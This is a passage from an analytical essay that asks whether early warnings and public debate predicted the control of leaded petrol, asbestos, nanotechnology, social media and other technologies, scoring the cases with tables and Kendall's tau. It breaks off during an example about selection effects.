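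The largest case ended on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, when Meta settled with most of the states. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it;
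- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

The judge has approved the settlement, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), and an independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta will pay more than $17 billion over ten years, but owes about $5.3 billion of that only if Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay a similar amount. If they do, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block lengthens. This addresses a weakness in regulating one company, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. However, Meta's obligations end after ten years, and Calvert notes the criticism that some of the changes would violate free-speech rights if a legislature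 imposed them.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), so the payment isn't proof of harm. A company facing demands for far more money may settle even if the case against it is weak. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, complained that the states never tried to show that any individual teenager had seen Meta's statements about safety, believed them and been harmed as a result. The Los Angeles jury did consider one person's injuries, but its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager.

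More verdicts would help, but companies keep settling. Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 individual complaints were pending against the four largest platforms in July. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Meta settled its part of the second Los Angeles trial on 30 October and Snap settled on 2 November, during jury selection.

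### Scoring the case

| | Indecency, strangers and children's data | Addictive design and mental health |
|---|---|---|
| First qualified warning | By 1996 | 2011 |
| Sustained public controversy | 1995 | About 2017 |
| First binding rule | 1996, mostly struck down; 2000 for children's data | 2023, in the European Union |
| Wide use | About 2006 | About 2006 |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | Not clearly dated | None yet; specialists disagree |
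| Hazard outcome | Real harm, but less from strangers than feared | Unknown |
| Benefit outcome | Mostly kept | Mostly kept so far |
| Attribution | Unclear | Too early to judge |

More than half of American teenagers who were online used social networks by late 2006, so that is a reasonable date for wide use. The law on children's data took effect six years before that date. The warning about mental health came five years after it, and the first binding rule that covered mental health came seventeen years after it. If the danger began with Instagram on smartphones, wide use could instead date to about 2014, which would put the warning three years before wide use and the rule nine years after.

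If the harm from social media turns out to be large, control will have failed, and the early debate will have done little to prevent that harm because it was about other hazards. If the harm is small, the hazard outcome was good without much regulation, and acting late did little damage. The main concern would then be the new rules, since age checks can force adults to identify themselves and bans can cut isolated teenagers off from friends.

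The benefit outcome is also less certain than it looks. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) reports that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. If teenagers feel the same way, they use much of what a well-enforced age limit would take away mainly because their friends use it.

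## Leaded petrol, asbestos, nanotechnology and two surveys of warnings

Leaded petrol comes up less often than the few famous technologies people usually cite when they argue about early warnings, but it is a harder test of the view that early debate and regulation lead to successful control. Scientists warned about it before it went on sale, newspapers covered its dangers for months, cities and states banned it, and its maker stopped selling it while a committee investigated. Most American cars still ran on it for about half a century afterwards.

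### The deaths at Bayway

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful engines, but ordinary petrol ignited too early in them and made them "knock". In December 1921 its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, at a cost of about a penny, stopped the knocking. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, later helped to develop CFCs.

Doctors already knew that lead damages the nerves and that small daily doses build up in the body. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the additive could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), follow this letter through the service's files. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have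 run them replied that they might take a year, that ordinary use should show whether there was a risk, and that the service should get its data from industry. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the industry about the danger, Midgley answered that the question had received serious thought, but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

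General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By the late summer of 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, a new company owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, had won the right to approve the results before publication. The bureau's staff left the word "lead" out of their letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

In the last week of October 1924, five men died of lead poisoning at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 who worked with the additive there had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at the Dayton laboratory and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers called the DuPont plant "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. Counts of the deaths at all three sites range from 11 in Rosner and Markowitz to at least 19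 in Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005).

The New York papers ran the story day after day. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and many other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

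The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the fifth man died and said there was little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the test animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

### The conference of 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, invited more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health to a meeting in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petrol. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and said drivers and pedestrians faced no such danger. Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control them across a whole country.

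The two sides disagreed most about the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the makers should have to show that the additive was harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof that it hurt the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. His argument would have been reasonable for a poison that acts within weeks, but people had worried about lead because it acts slowly. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Henderson's April prediction that the poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

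The companies also said that they had no alternative, which Kovarik shows they knew was untrue. Blending petrol with alcohol or benzene also stopped engines knocking, two dozen countries used alcohol blends, and Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on fuel that was 30 per cent alcohol. The alternatives had drawbacks, since benzene causes cancer and Midgley thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, but the conference never compared them. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that Cumming had meant to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the conference ended after less than seven hours.

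At the end of that day, Ethyl announced that it would suspend production and sales until a committee of independent scientists had reported. Production stopped for more than nine months. Hamilton was delighted. An observer in the summer of 1925 could have called the affair a model of early control.

The committee took seven months. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati, some of whom had worked with leaded petrol for up to two years. Some of the men had slightly damaged blood cells, but none had the usual outward signs of lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead people breathed in the street, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the oil:

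share of the lead reaching the air = 30% × ½ = 15%

The test engine had run for only 1,000 hours. Lead builds up in a new engine, but the engine cannot keep storing it for years, so most of the lead must eventually leave through the exhaust.

In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided that the government regulated it. But the members knew their study was limited, and warned that wider use might cause chronic disease. They said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. The Public Health Service never did the research. It recommended a limit of three cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, Ethyl agreed, and no national regulation followed.

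The committee's report on leaded petrol was cautious and fairly honest, but unlike the recombinant DNA rules and the Montreal Protocol, it did not make anyone responsible for reviewing the question later. American officials treated its interim conclusion as final.

### Fifty years of leaded petrol

For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did nearly all the research on leaded petrol. The most important was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. He took this as proof that lead in the body was natural, but the farmers' food and utensils contained lead.

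The committee had asked the government to keep watching for danger. Ten years later, in 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called entirely safe for the public. By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive.

The challenge eventually came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to work out the age of the Earth. He was measuring lead in rocks, but lead from the air, water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that people now carried far more lead than their ancestors had, so typical levels were not natural. Ethyl offered him research money, which he refused. He then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

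But the additive disappeared largely because car makers fitted catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet the exhaust limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The EPA proposed separate limits on lead in February 1972 on health grounds, but *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support them in public. Ethyl sued, and industry advertisements claimed that unleaded petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The company won in 1974 but lost on appeal in 1976. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and the limit from 1986 was 0.1 grams. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

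The alarm of the 1920s seems to have contributed almost nothing to this. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the 1974 case knew it had happened. In 1984 the *New York Times* called a Chicago ban on leaded petrol the first of its kind, although its own reporters had covered New York's ban sixty years earlier. Newspapers in the 1920s had concentrated on the danger in the factories, and the controversy did make the companies improve conditions there.

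### How much harm the lead did

Children also swallowed lead in paint, water and canned food, but the phase-out of leaded petrol gave researchers a good way to find out how much petrol mattered. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by 50 per cent, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent. Blood lead fell similarly in other countries when they stopped adding lead to petrol.

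In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Health officials now consider a child with 3.5 unusually exposed, and the average child of the 1970s had nearly five times that.

McFarland and colleagues, whose results *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) summarises, estimated that leaded petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points. Spread over roughly 320 million people, that is:

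824 ÷ 320 ≈ 2.6 points each

A loss of this size would be hard to notice in one person. But if scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 2.6 points raises the share below 70 from about 2.3 to 3.4 per cent. The estimated loss is calculated from how much a given amount of lead lowers a child's score, which researchers infer from studies that cannot perfectly separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. Even half the estimated loss, though, would make leaded petrol one of the most harmful consumer products ever sold.

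Lead also raises blood pressure. A 1985 EPA study, cited in Type Investigations (2000), estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 people a year in the United States before the phase-out. Most other countries had adopted leaded petrol too, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) attributes millions of early deaths worldwide to it.

The public argument of the 1920s was over within about two years. A defender of early attention could say that this was too short to count, and that Henderson might have won if the argument had continued. That may be true, but it greatly weakens the claim that early attention predicts control, because nobody in 1925 could have known that the attention would stop. Anyone who took comfort from it then would have been wrong.

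### Asbestos

British officials made a similar mistake with asbestos, a cheap, fire-resistant fibrous mineral used in pipes, roofs, brakes and ships. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust injured workers. Its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. More deaths followed, but the government waited until 1928 to order a proper survey. It found lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers examined, and in most of those who had spent twenty years in the trade.

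In 1931 Britain adopted rules on dust in asbestos factories. They covered only certain manufacturing processes, so they did not protect the builders, dockers and shipyard workers who cut and handled the finished material. Officials prosecuted firms only twice in nearly forty years. Asbestos use grew, and researchers found that it also caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. Needleman and Gee report that manufacturers asked researchers to replace the word "cancer" with less familiar terms such as "tumour". Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999, and mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people there a year.

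In both cases, the workers who made the product drew attention because they fell ill first and in one place. Officials or companies then made the factories somewhat safer, which allowed sales to grow. The larger harm came from the product's use outside the factories.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. People feared it well before its products arrived. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and, if they escaped, might turn everything on Earth into more machines, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the idea in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Environmental groups raised more ordinary worries about what very small particles might do inside the body.

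McCray and Eardley-Pryor describe in *Take a Little Risk?* how quickly these health and safety concerns became central to policy debates. Both supporters and opponents used earlier controversies in their arguments, including those over nuclear power, asbestos, recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops. The concerns may therefore have received early attention because officials and companies had seen what happened in those cases, rather than because the new hazard was especially large.

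A 2003 American law made public participation part of the government's nanotechnology programme. It was a research law that restricted no particular hazard, so it doesn't count as a binding rule. Berkeley, California, probably adopted the first such rule in 2006, when it required companies to report what they knew about the dangers of the nanoparticles they handled.

In an article for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and a co-author say the early discussions laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. Maynard helped lead that work, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge. The discussions may have prevented a public backlash like the one against modified crops, but they cannot have prevented grey goo, because nobody has come close to building a machine that could cause it. Companies mostly used nanotechnology to make better coatings, sunscreens and computer chips.

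One unresolved worry is that some carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin and strong fibres, have a shape similar to asbestos. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation like that caused by asbestos. Handling a tennis racket that contains nanotubes is a very different kind of exposure, but people who make the fibres could breathe them in. If nanotubes cause disease after as long a delay as asbestos does, the first cases might not appear until the 2030s or later.

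| | Leaded petrol, United States | Asbestos, Britain | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First qualified warning | October 1922 | 1898 | 1986 for self-copying machines, early 2000s for particles |
| Sustained public controversy | October 1924 | 1970s | Early 2000s |
| First binding rule | 1924, in cities and states | 1931, for factory dust | 2006, in one city |
| Wide use | Mid-1930s | 1930s | About 2010 |
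| Accepted evidence of large harm | Late 1970s | 1930 for lung scarring, 1960s for cancer | None |
| Hazard outcome | Very large harm | Very large harm | No disaster; inhaled fibres unknown |
| Benefit outcome | Little lost in the phase-out | Little lost after the bans | Nearly all kept |
| Attribution | Phase-out ended most of the exposure, fifty years late | Bans reduced exposure, very late | Main feared hazard probably absent anyway |

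The warning about leaded petrol came about thirteen years before wide use, and the controversy and first bans came about eleven years before. If wide use is dated from 1930 instead, these lead times are eight and six years. Even those are longer than the lead times for recombinant DNA, the most admired case of scientific caution, which were about seven years for the warning and four for the controversy and rules. Longer lead times were supposed to be reassuring, but leaded petrol did enormous harm.

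### Mazur's 31 warnings

Adding a few more hand-picked cases does not make a fair sample. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried to be more systematic in a book that Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews. He took 31 public controversies over health hazards between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless had published in 1977, rather than choosing the cases himself. A generation later, scientists knew much more about which fears had been justified.

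Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 invalid. The two groups usually differed from the start. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing normal research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health scares.

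Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were neither more nor less likely to be true than warnings that received routine coverage. With only 31 cases, Mazur could have missed a moderate difference, but a strong one should have shown up. This is evidence against treating a loud debate as a sign that a hazard is real, and against the sceptics who treat it as a sign that the hazard is imaginary.

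These rules of thumb have exceptions. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which warned about DDT and other pesticides, was right about the damage to wildlife, but its warning looked weak by Mazur's criteria. Carson was a writer without a post at a research institution, and the book appeared soon after two other scares, over weedkiller on cranberries and over thalidomide.

Mazur tested whether warnings were true, not whether attention to them led to control. The warnings about leaded petrol fall outside the period he studied, but they would have done well on his main criterion because they came from professors at Harvard and Yale with long experience of lead and gases. They were correct, but the government failed to act on them for half a century. Lawless's list included only issues that had become controversial, so it cannot show what happened to warnings that nobody noticed.

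### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A government that reacts to every early warning will sometimes regulate things that are safe. To find out how often this happens, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites for cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They also interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 cases, most of which came from a handful of books, several of them very critical of regulation.

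They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had taken mandatory measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They defined high confidence as at least 67 per cent. For each case they consulted reviews by international scientific bodies first, then national ones, and then the research itself if there was no suitable review.

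| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| An alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered too few risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

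The nitrites case shows why so many categories were needed. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. American officials decided against a ban, lowered the permitted amount and required an added ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Critics called the episode a baseless scare, but both dangers were real, and the officials had reduced one without increasing the other.

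The four accepted false positives have little in common:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the crop again. The disease returned but did far less damage.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it did so through a mechanism that does not seem to matter in people.
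- From the late 1960s the FDA stopped approving the use of radiation to kill germs in food. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive only for consumers' health, since they did not find the same evidence of safety for workers.
- In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate every American against swine flu.

The swine flu decision did the most harm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one had died. Earlier new strains had all led to large epidemics, so the experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme in December. By then doctors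 had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, and they may be right. This case and the maize one were wrong forecasts about natural diseases, so only saccharin and food irradiation were false alarms about a technology.

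### Are false alarms really rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with real hazards on which nobody acted. Their list contained only alleged false alarms, so we can't tell from the four out of 88, about 5 per cent, what share of all regulations turn out to be unnecessary. Finding that share would require a fair sample of regulations, including those that nobody complained about, and a check of how many dealt with a real danger.

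The list was also incomplete. It omitted recombinant DNA research, although NIH imposed enforceable rules on it and specialists later became confident that the standard laboratory bacterium was harmless. The case seems to meet both of Hansen and Tickner's conditions, at least for experiments with that strain. If they missed such a famous candidate, they probably missed obscure ones too.

The undecided cases matter even more, because they make up over a third of the list and none of them could count as a false positive until the evidence of safety was strong. Leaving them out raises the share of false positives to 4 out of 56, or 7 per cent. Comparing only the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged either real or false gives 4 out of 32, or 13 per cent. If every undecided case turned out to be false, the share would be 36 out of 88, or 41 per cent. That is very unlikely, but their count does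 not exclude it. Some cases have already moved in that direction. For example, a review that the World Health Organization commissioned concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

Two people can also reach different verdicts on the same scare. In 1959 American officials warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. The review of Mazur's book calls the warning a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could try. The two surveys are also not independent evidence, because Mazur's book is one of the sources for the 88 cases.

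Their standard for a real risk was much easier to meet than their standard for a false one. They counted a case as real if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, however slightly. Benzene in Perrier mineral water counted because benzene causes cancer, although the bottles that the company recalled in 1990 contained only traces of it. Many critics of regulation complain that governments spend too much on small dangers, and a study that looks only for dangers that do not exist cannot test that complaint.

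The comparison with unheeded warnings is weaker still, because Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms but did not count unheeded warnings in the same way. The European Environment Agency chose cases such as leaded petrol and asbestos for its volumes because people had ignored the warnings, so comparing the two sets of cases cannot show which error is more common.

The study does show that accusations of false alarm are often wrong. Critics of regulation had good reason to cite their strongest examples of false alarms, yet nearly a third of the examples were real dangers, including lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some industries deliberately encourage such accusations, as the makers of leaded petrol did when they dismissed Patterson.

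They also argue that false positives tend to do less damage because people can quickly correct them. Their cases only partly support this. Officials stopped the swine flu programme within months, but the FDA took about fifteen years to start approving irradiated food again, and saccharin carried its warning label until 2000. In both slow cases, though, the mistake did fairly little harm because people had other ways to sweeten coffee or keep food safe, whereas children in the 1960s had no way to avoid breathing lead.

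## Counting the cases

Comparing all eight scored technologies is a fairer test than trading examples, because both sides have some. Recombinant DNA supports early attention, while leaded petrol and asbestos count against it. In the table, the number in brackets after each date is how many years before wide use the attention came. It is negative if attention came after the technology had spread.

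| Technology | First warning | Public controversy | First binding rule | Wide use | Accepted large harm | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 (+7) | 1976 (+4) | 1976 (+4) | 1980 | None | Good |
| CFCs | 1974 (−6) | 1974 (−6) | 1975 (−7) | 1968 | 1988 | Good |
| Nuclear power, US | 1956 (+19) | 1969 (+6) | 1954 (+21) | 1975 | None at home | Mixed |
| Modified crops, US | 1983 (+17) | 1984 (+16) | 1986 (+14) | 2000 | None from food | Mixed |
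| Social media and mental health | 2011 (−5) | 2017 (−11) | 2023 (−17) | 2006 | None yet | Unknown |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 (+13) | 1924 (+11) | 1924 (+11) | 1935 | 1978 | Bad |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 (+37) | 1964 (−29) | 1931 (+4) | 1935 | 1930 for scarring, 1964 for cancer | Bad |
| Nanotechnology | 1986 (+24) | 2002 (+8) | 2006 (+4) | 2010 | None | Good |

Some of these dates are approximate, so 1935 stands for "the 1930s" and 2002 for "the early 2000s". The asbestos controversy starts a little earlier here than in the previous table because, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the media kept the subject high on the political agenda from 1964 to 1975. The European Environment Agency gives the same warning dates for asbestos and CFCs, though it acknowledges that people may have missed earlier clues about CFCs.

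The overall verdict combines the hazard and benefit outcomes. Nuclear power is mixed because the United States lost much of the potential benefit, and modified crops are mixed because of resistant weeds and possible harm from spraying. The verdict does not depend on what caused the outcome, so recombinant DNA and nanotechnology count as good even though the main feared hazards were probably tiny or absent anyway. Counting them as good favors the hopeful view that early attention predicts success, since both technologies drew early attention.

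### Early by which clock?

Experts warned about six of the eight technologies early, meaning before wide use. Of these, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology turned out well, nuclear power and modified crops had mixed results, and leaded petrol and asbestos went badly. Warnings came late for CFCs, which turned out well, and for social media, where the outcome is unknown. Using the first binding rules instead of expert warnings gives the same early and late groups, although the asbestos rules came only a few years before wide use. Using public controversy moves asbestos to the late group, which leaves two good outcomes, two mixed ones and one bad one among the early cases.

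CFCs, one of the two late cases, are also the only technology in the table with a good outcome that rules mostly caused.

All eight warnings were early by the harm clock, because each came before specialists accepted that the technology had done large damage, if they ever have. Since every case had an early warning, early warnings cannot distinguish the good outcomes from the bad ones. The timing of public controversy is slightly more informative, because controversy came late only for asbestos, which went badly, but one late case cannot establish a pattern.

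Longer warnings before harm did not go with better outcomes either. Among the three technologies with a date for large harm, the warning came 14 years ahead for CFCs, 32 for asbestos and 56 for leaded petrol. Only CFCs, which had the shortest warning, were controlled successfully. One likely reason is that when harm is slow to appear, the warning comes long before it, but companies also have decades to sell the product before the damage is obvious. Gee and Greenberg put the average delay between first exposure to asbestos and mesothelioma at about 40 years.

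### A rank correlation

Dividing technologies into early and late throws away information, since a lead of four years counts the same as one of twenty. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, uses the whole order. To calculate it, take every possible pair of cases. A pair agrees if the technology with the longer lead also had the better outcome, and disagrees if it had the worse one. Then:

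tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Eight cases make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If social media goes in the middle with the mixed cases for now, seven pairs have equal verdicts and count as neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so tau can be at most 21 ÷ 28 = 0.75.

These are the other 21 pairs, with lead time measured from public controversy to wide use:

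| Technology with the better outcome | Had a longer lead than (agrees) | Had a shorter lead than (disagrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Social media, asbestos | Nuclear power, modified crops, leaded petrol |
| CFCs | Social media, asbestos | Nuclear power, modified crops, leaded petrol |
| Nanotechnology | Nuclear power, social media, asbestos | Modified crops, leaded petrol |
| Nuclear power | Asbestos | Leaded petrol |
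| Modified crops | Leaded petrol, asbestos | None |
| Social media | Asbestos | Leaded petrol |

Eleven pairs agree and ten disagree, so:

tau = (11 − 10) ÷ 28 ≈ 0.04

That is almost exactly what we would expect if early controversy were unrelated to the outcome. Six of the eleven agreeing pairs involve asbestos, because its controversy came last and its outcome was among the worst. Without asbestos, tau falls to −0.24.

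Tau is −0.25 for expert warnings and −0.18 for binding rules. Asbestos lowers the figure for warnings because it had the longest lead and one of the worst outcomes.

### Changing the disputed verdicts

Several of these verdicts are debatable, so the next table shows tau recalculated with different ones. Social media count as good if they prove nearly harmless, and modified crops count as good if only food safety matters.

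| Verdicts | Tau from warnings | Tau from controversies | Tau from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | −0.25 | +0.04 | −0.18 |
| Nuclear power good (hazard only) | −0.14 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Nuclear power bad (benefit only) | −0.32 | +0.04 | −0.32 |
| Social media good | −0.36 | −0.14 | −0.36 |
| Social media bad | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Modified crops good | −0.21 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
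| Nuclear power and modified crops good, social media bad | −0.04 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Nuclear power bad, social media good | −0.39 | −0.11 | −0.46 |

The best result for the hopeful view is +0.25. Reaching it requires settling all three disputed verdicts in that view's favour and dating the American controversy over modified crops to 1984, when people were arguing about bacteria. Most of the other values are negative.

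The correlation depends as much on the choice of hazard as on the verdict. If attention to social media is dated from 1995, when Congress was debating online pornography, it counts as early rather than late, even though pornography was the wrong hazard. With the original verdicts, this change lowers the correlation for controversies from +0.04 to −0.14.

### How little eight cases can prove

Even a striking pattern in so few cases would be weak evidence. Suppose that, among five technologies, the longest lead went with the best outcome, the second longest with the second best, and so on. Five outcomes can fall in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. One of these matches the lead times exactly and one reverses them exactly, so luck alone would produce a perfect pattern in one direction or the other 2 times in 120, or 1.7 per cent of the time. A perfect pattern would therefore be fairly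 convincing, but if just two neighbouring cases swapped places, the chance of a pattern at least that strong would rise to 10 in 120, or 8.3 per cent.

Splitting eight technologies into two groups is even more fragile. Suppose four had early attention and four did not, and four turned out well and four badly. There are 70 ways to choose which four turn out well, and only two of them put all the good outcomes in the same group, so the chance of a perfect split by luck is 2 in 70, or 2.9 per cent. If one early case goes badly and one late case goes well, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 34 in 70, or nearly half.

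The real cases are far from a perfect pattern. They are also not independent, since people who worried early about nanotechnology had asbestos and genetically modified crops in mind, and Thomas Midgley helped develop both leaded petrol and CFCs. The eight cases therefore provide less information than they would if they were unrelated.

The same weakness limits what a sceptic can conclude. With eight cases, chance would typically move tau about 0.3 away from zero even if lead time and outcome were unrelated. A modest benefit or harm from early attention could therefore easily go undetected, but a very strong relationship is much harder to reconcile with the table.

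### How far early attention should move a forecast

Most people who ask about early attention want to know how much more hopeful it should make them about a new technology. A likelihood ratio answers this directly. It is how much more often a sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. If 60 per cent of technologies that turned out well had early public debates, and 40 per cent of those that turned out badly did too, the likelihood ratio of an early debate is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. To use it, multiply:

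new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who thinks a good outcome is as likely as a bad one starts with odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 1.5 makes the odds 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60 per cent. A ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 50 per cent, and a ratio below 1 means that the sign makes a good outcome less likely.

A rough range for early attention comes from sorting the eight technologies into good and bad outcomes in the ways that most help and most hurt the hopeful view. The kindest sorting uses public controversy, counts nuclear power and modified crops as good, and counts social media as bad. Four of the five good cases then had early attention, against one of the three bad ones:

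(4 ÷ 5) ÷ (1 ÷ 3) = 2.4

The harshest uses expert warnings, counts nuclear power and modified crops as bad, and counts social media as good. Only two of the four good cases then had early attention, against all four bad ones:

(2 ÷ 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 4) = 0.5

Fractions such as "all four" are too extreme to take literally, because one more case could change them a lot. A common correction adds one imaginary early case and one imaginary late case to each group. The most favorable ratio then becomes (5 ÷ 7) ÷ (2 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.8, and the least favorable becomes (3 ÷ 6) ÷ (5 ÷ 6) = 0.6.

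A defensible range for the ratio is therefore about 0.6 to 1.8. Someone who starts at even odds should end up between 38 and 64 per cent, not far from where they started. Mazur's count of health scares, which Resources for the Future reviewed, also implies a ratio near 1 for heavy publicity, but that ratio measures how well publicity predicts that a warning is true, not that society will act on it. The range allows for disagreement about verdicts and dates, but it wrongly assumes that the eight technologies are a fair sample of all technologies.

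### The cases people remember

A selection effect is a distortion caused by examining an unfair sample of cases. It can make two things look related when they are not. Suppose that 50 technologies drew early attention and 50 did not, and that attention made no difference, so 40 in each group turned out well. Historians then remember most of the disasters and a few celebrated successes, but forget most of the fears that came to nothing and nearly all the harmless inventions that nobody worried about.

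| | Happened | Remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention, good outcome | 40 | 8 |
| Early attention, bad outcome | 10 | 8 |
| No early attention, good outcome | 40 | 2 |
| No early attention, bad outcome | 10 | 8 |

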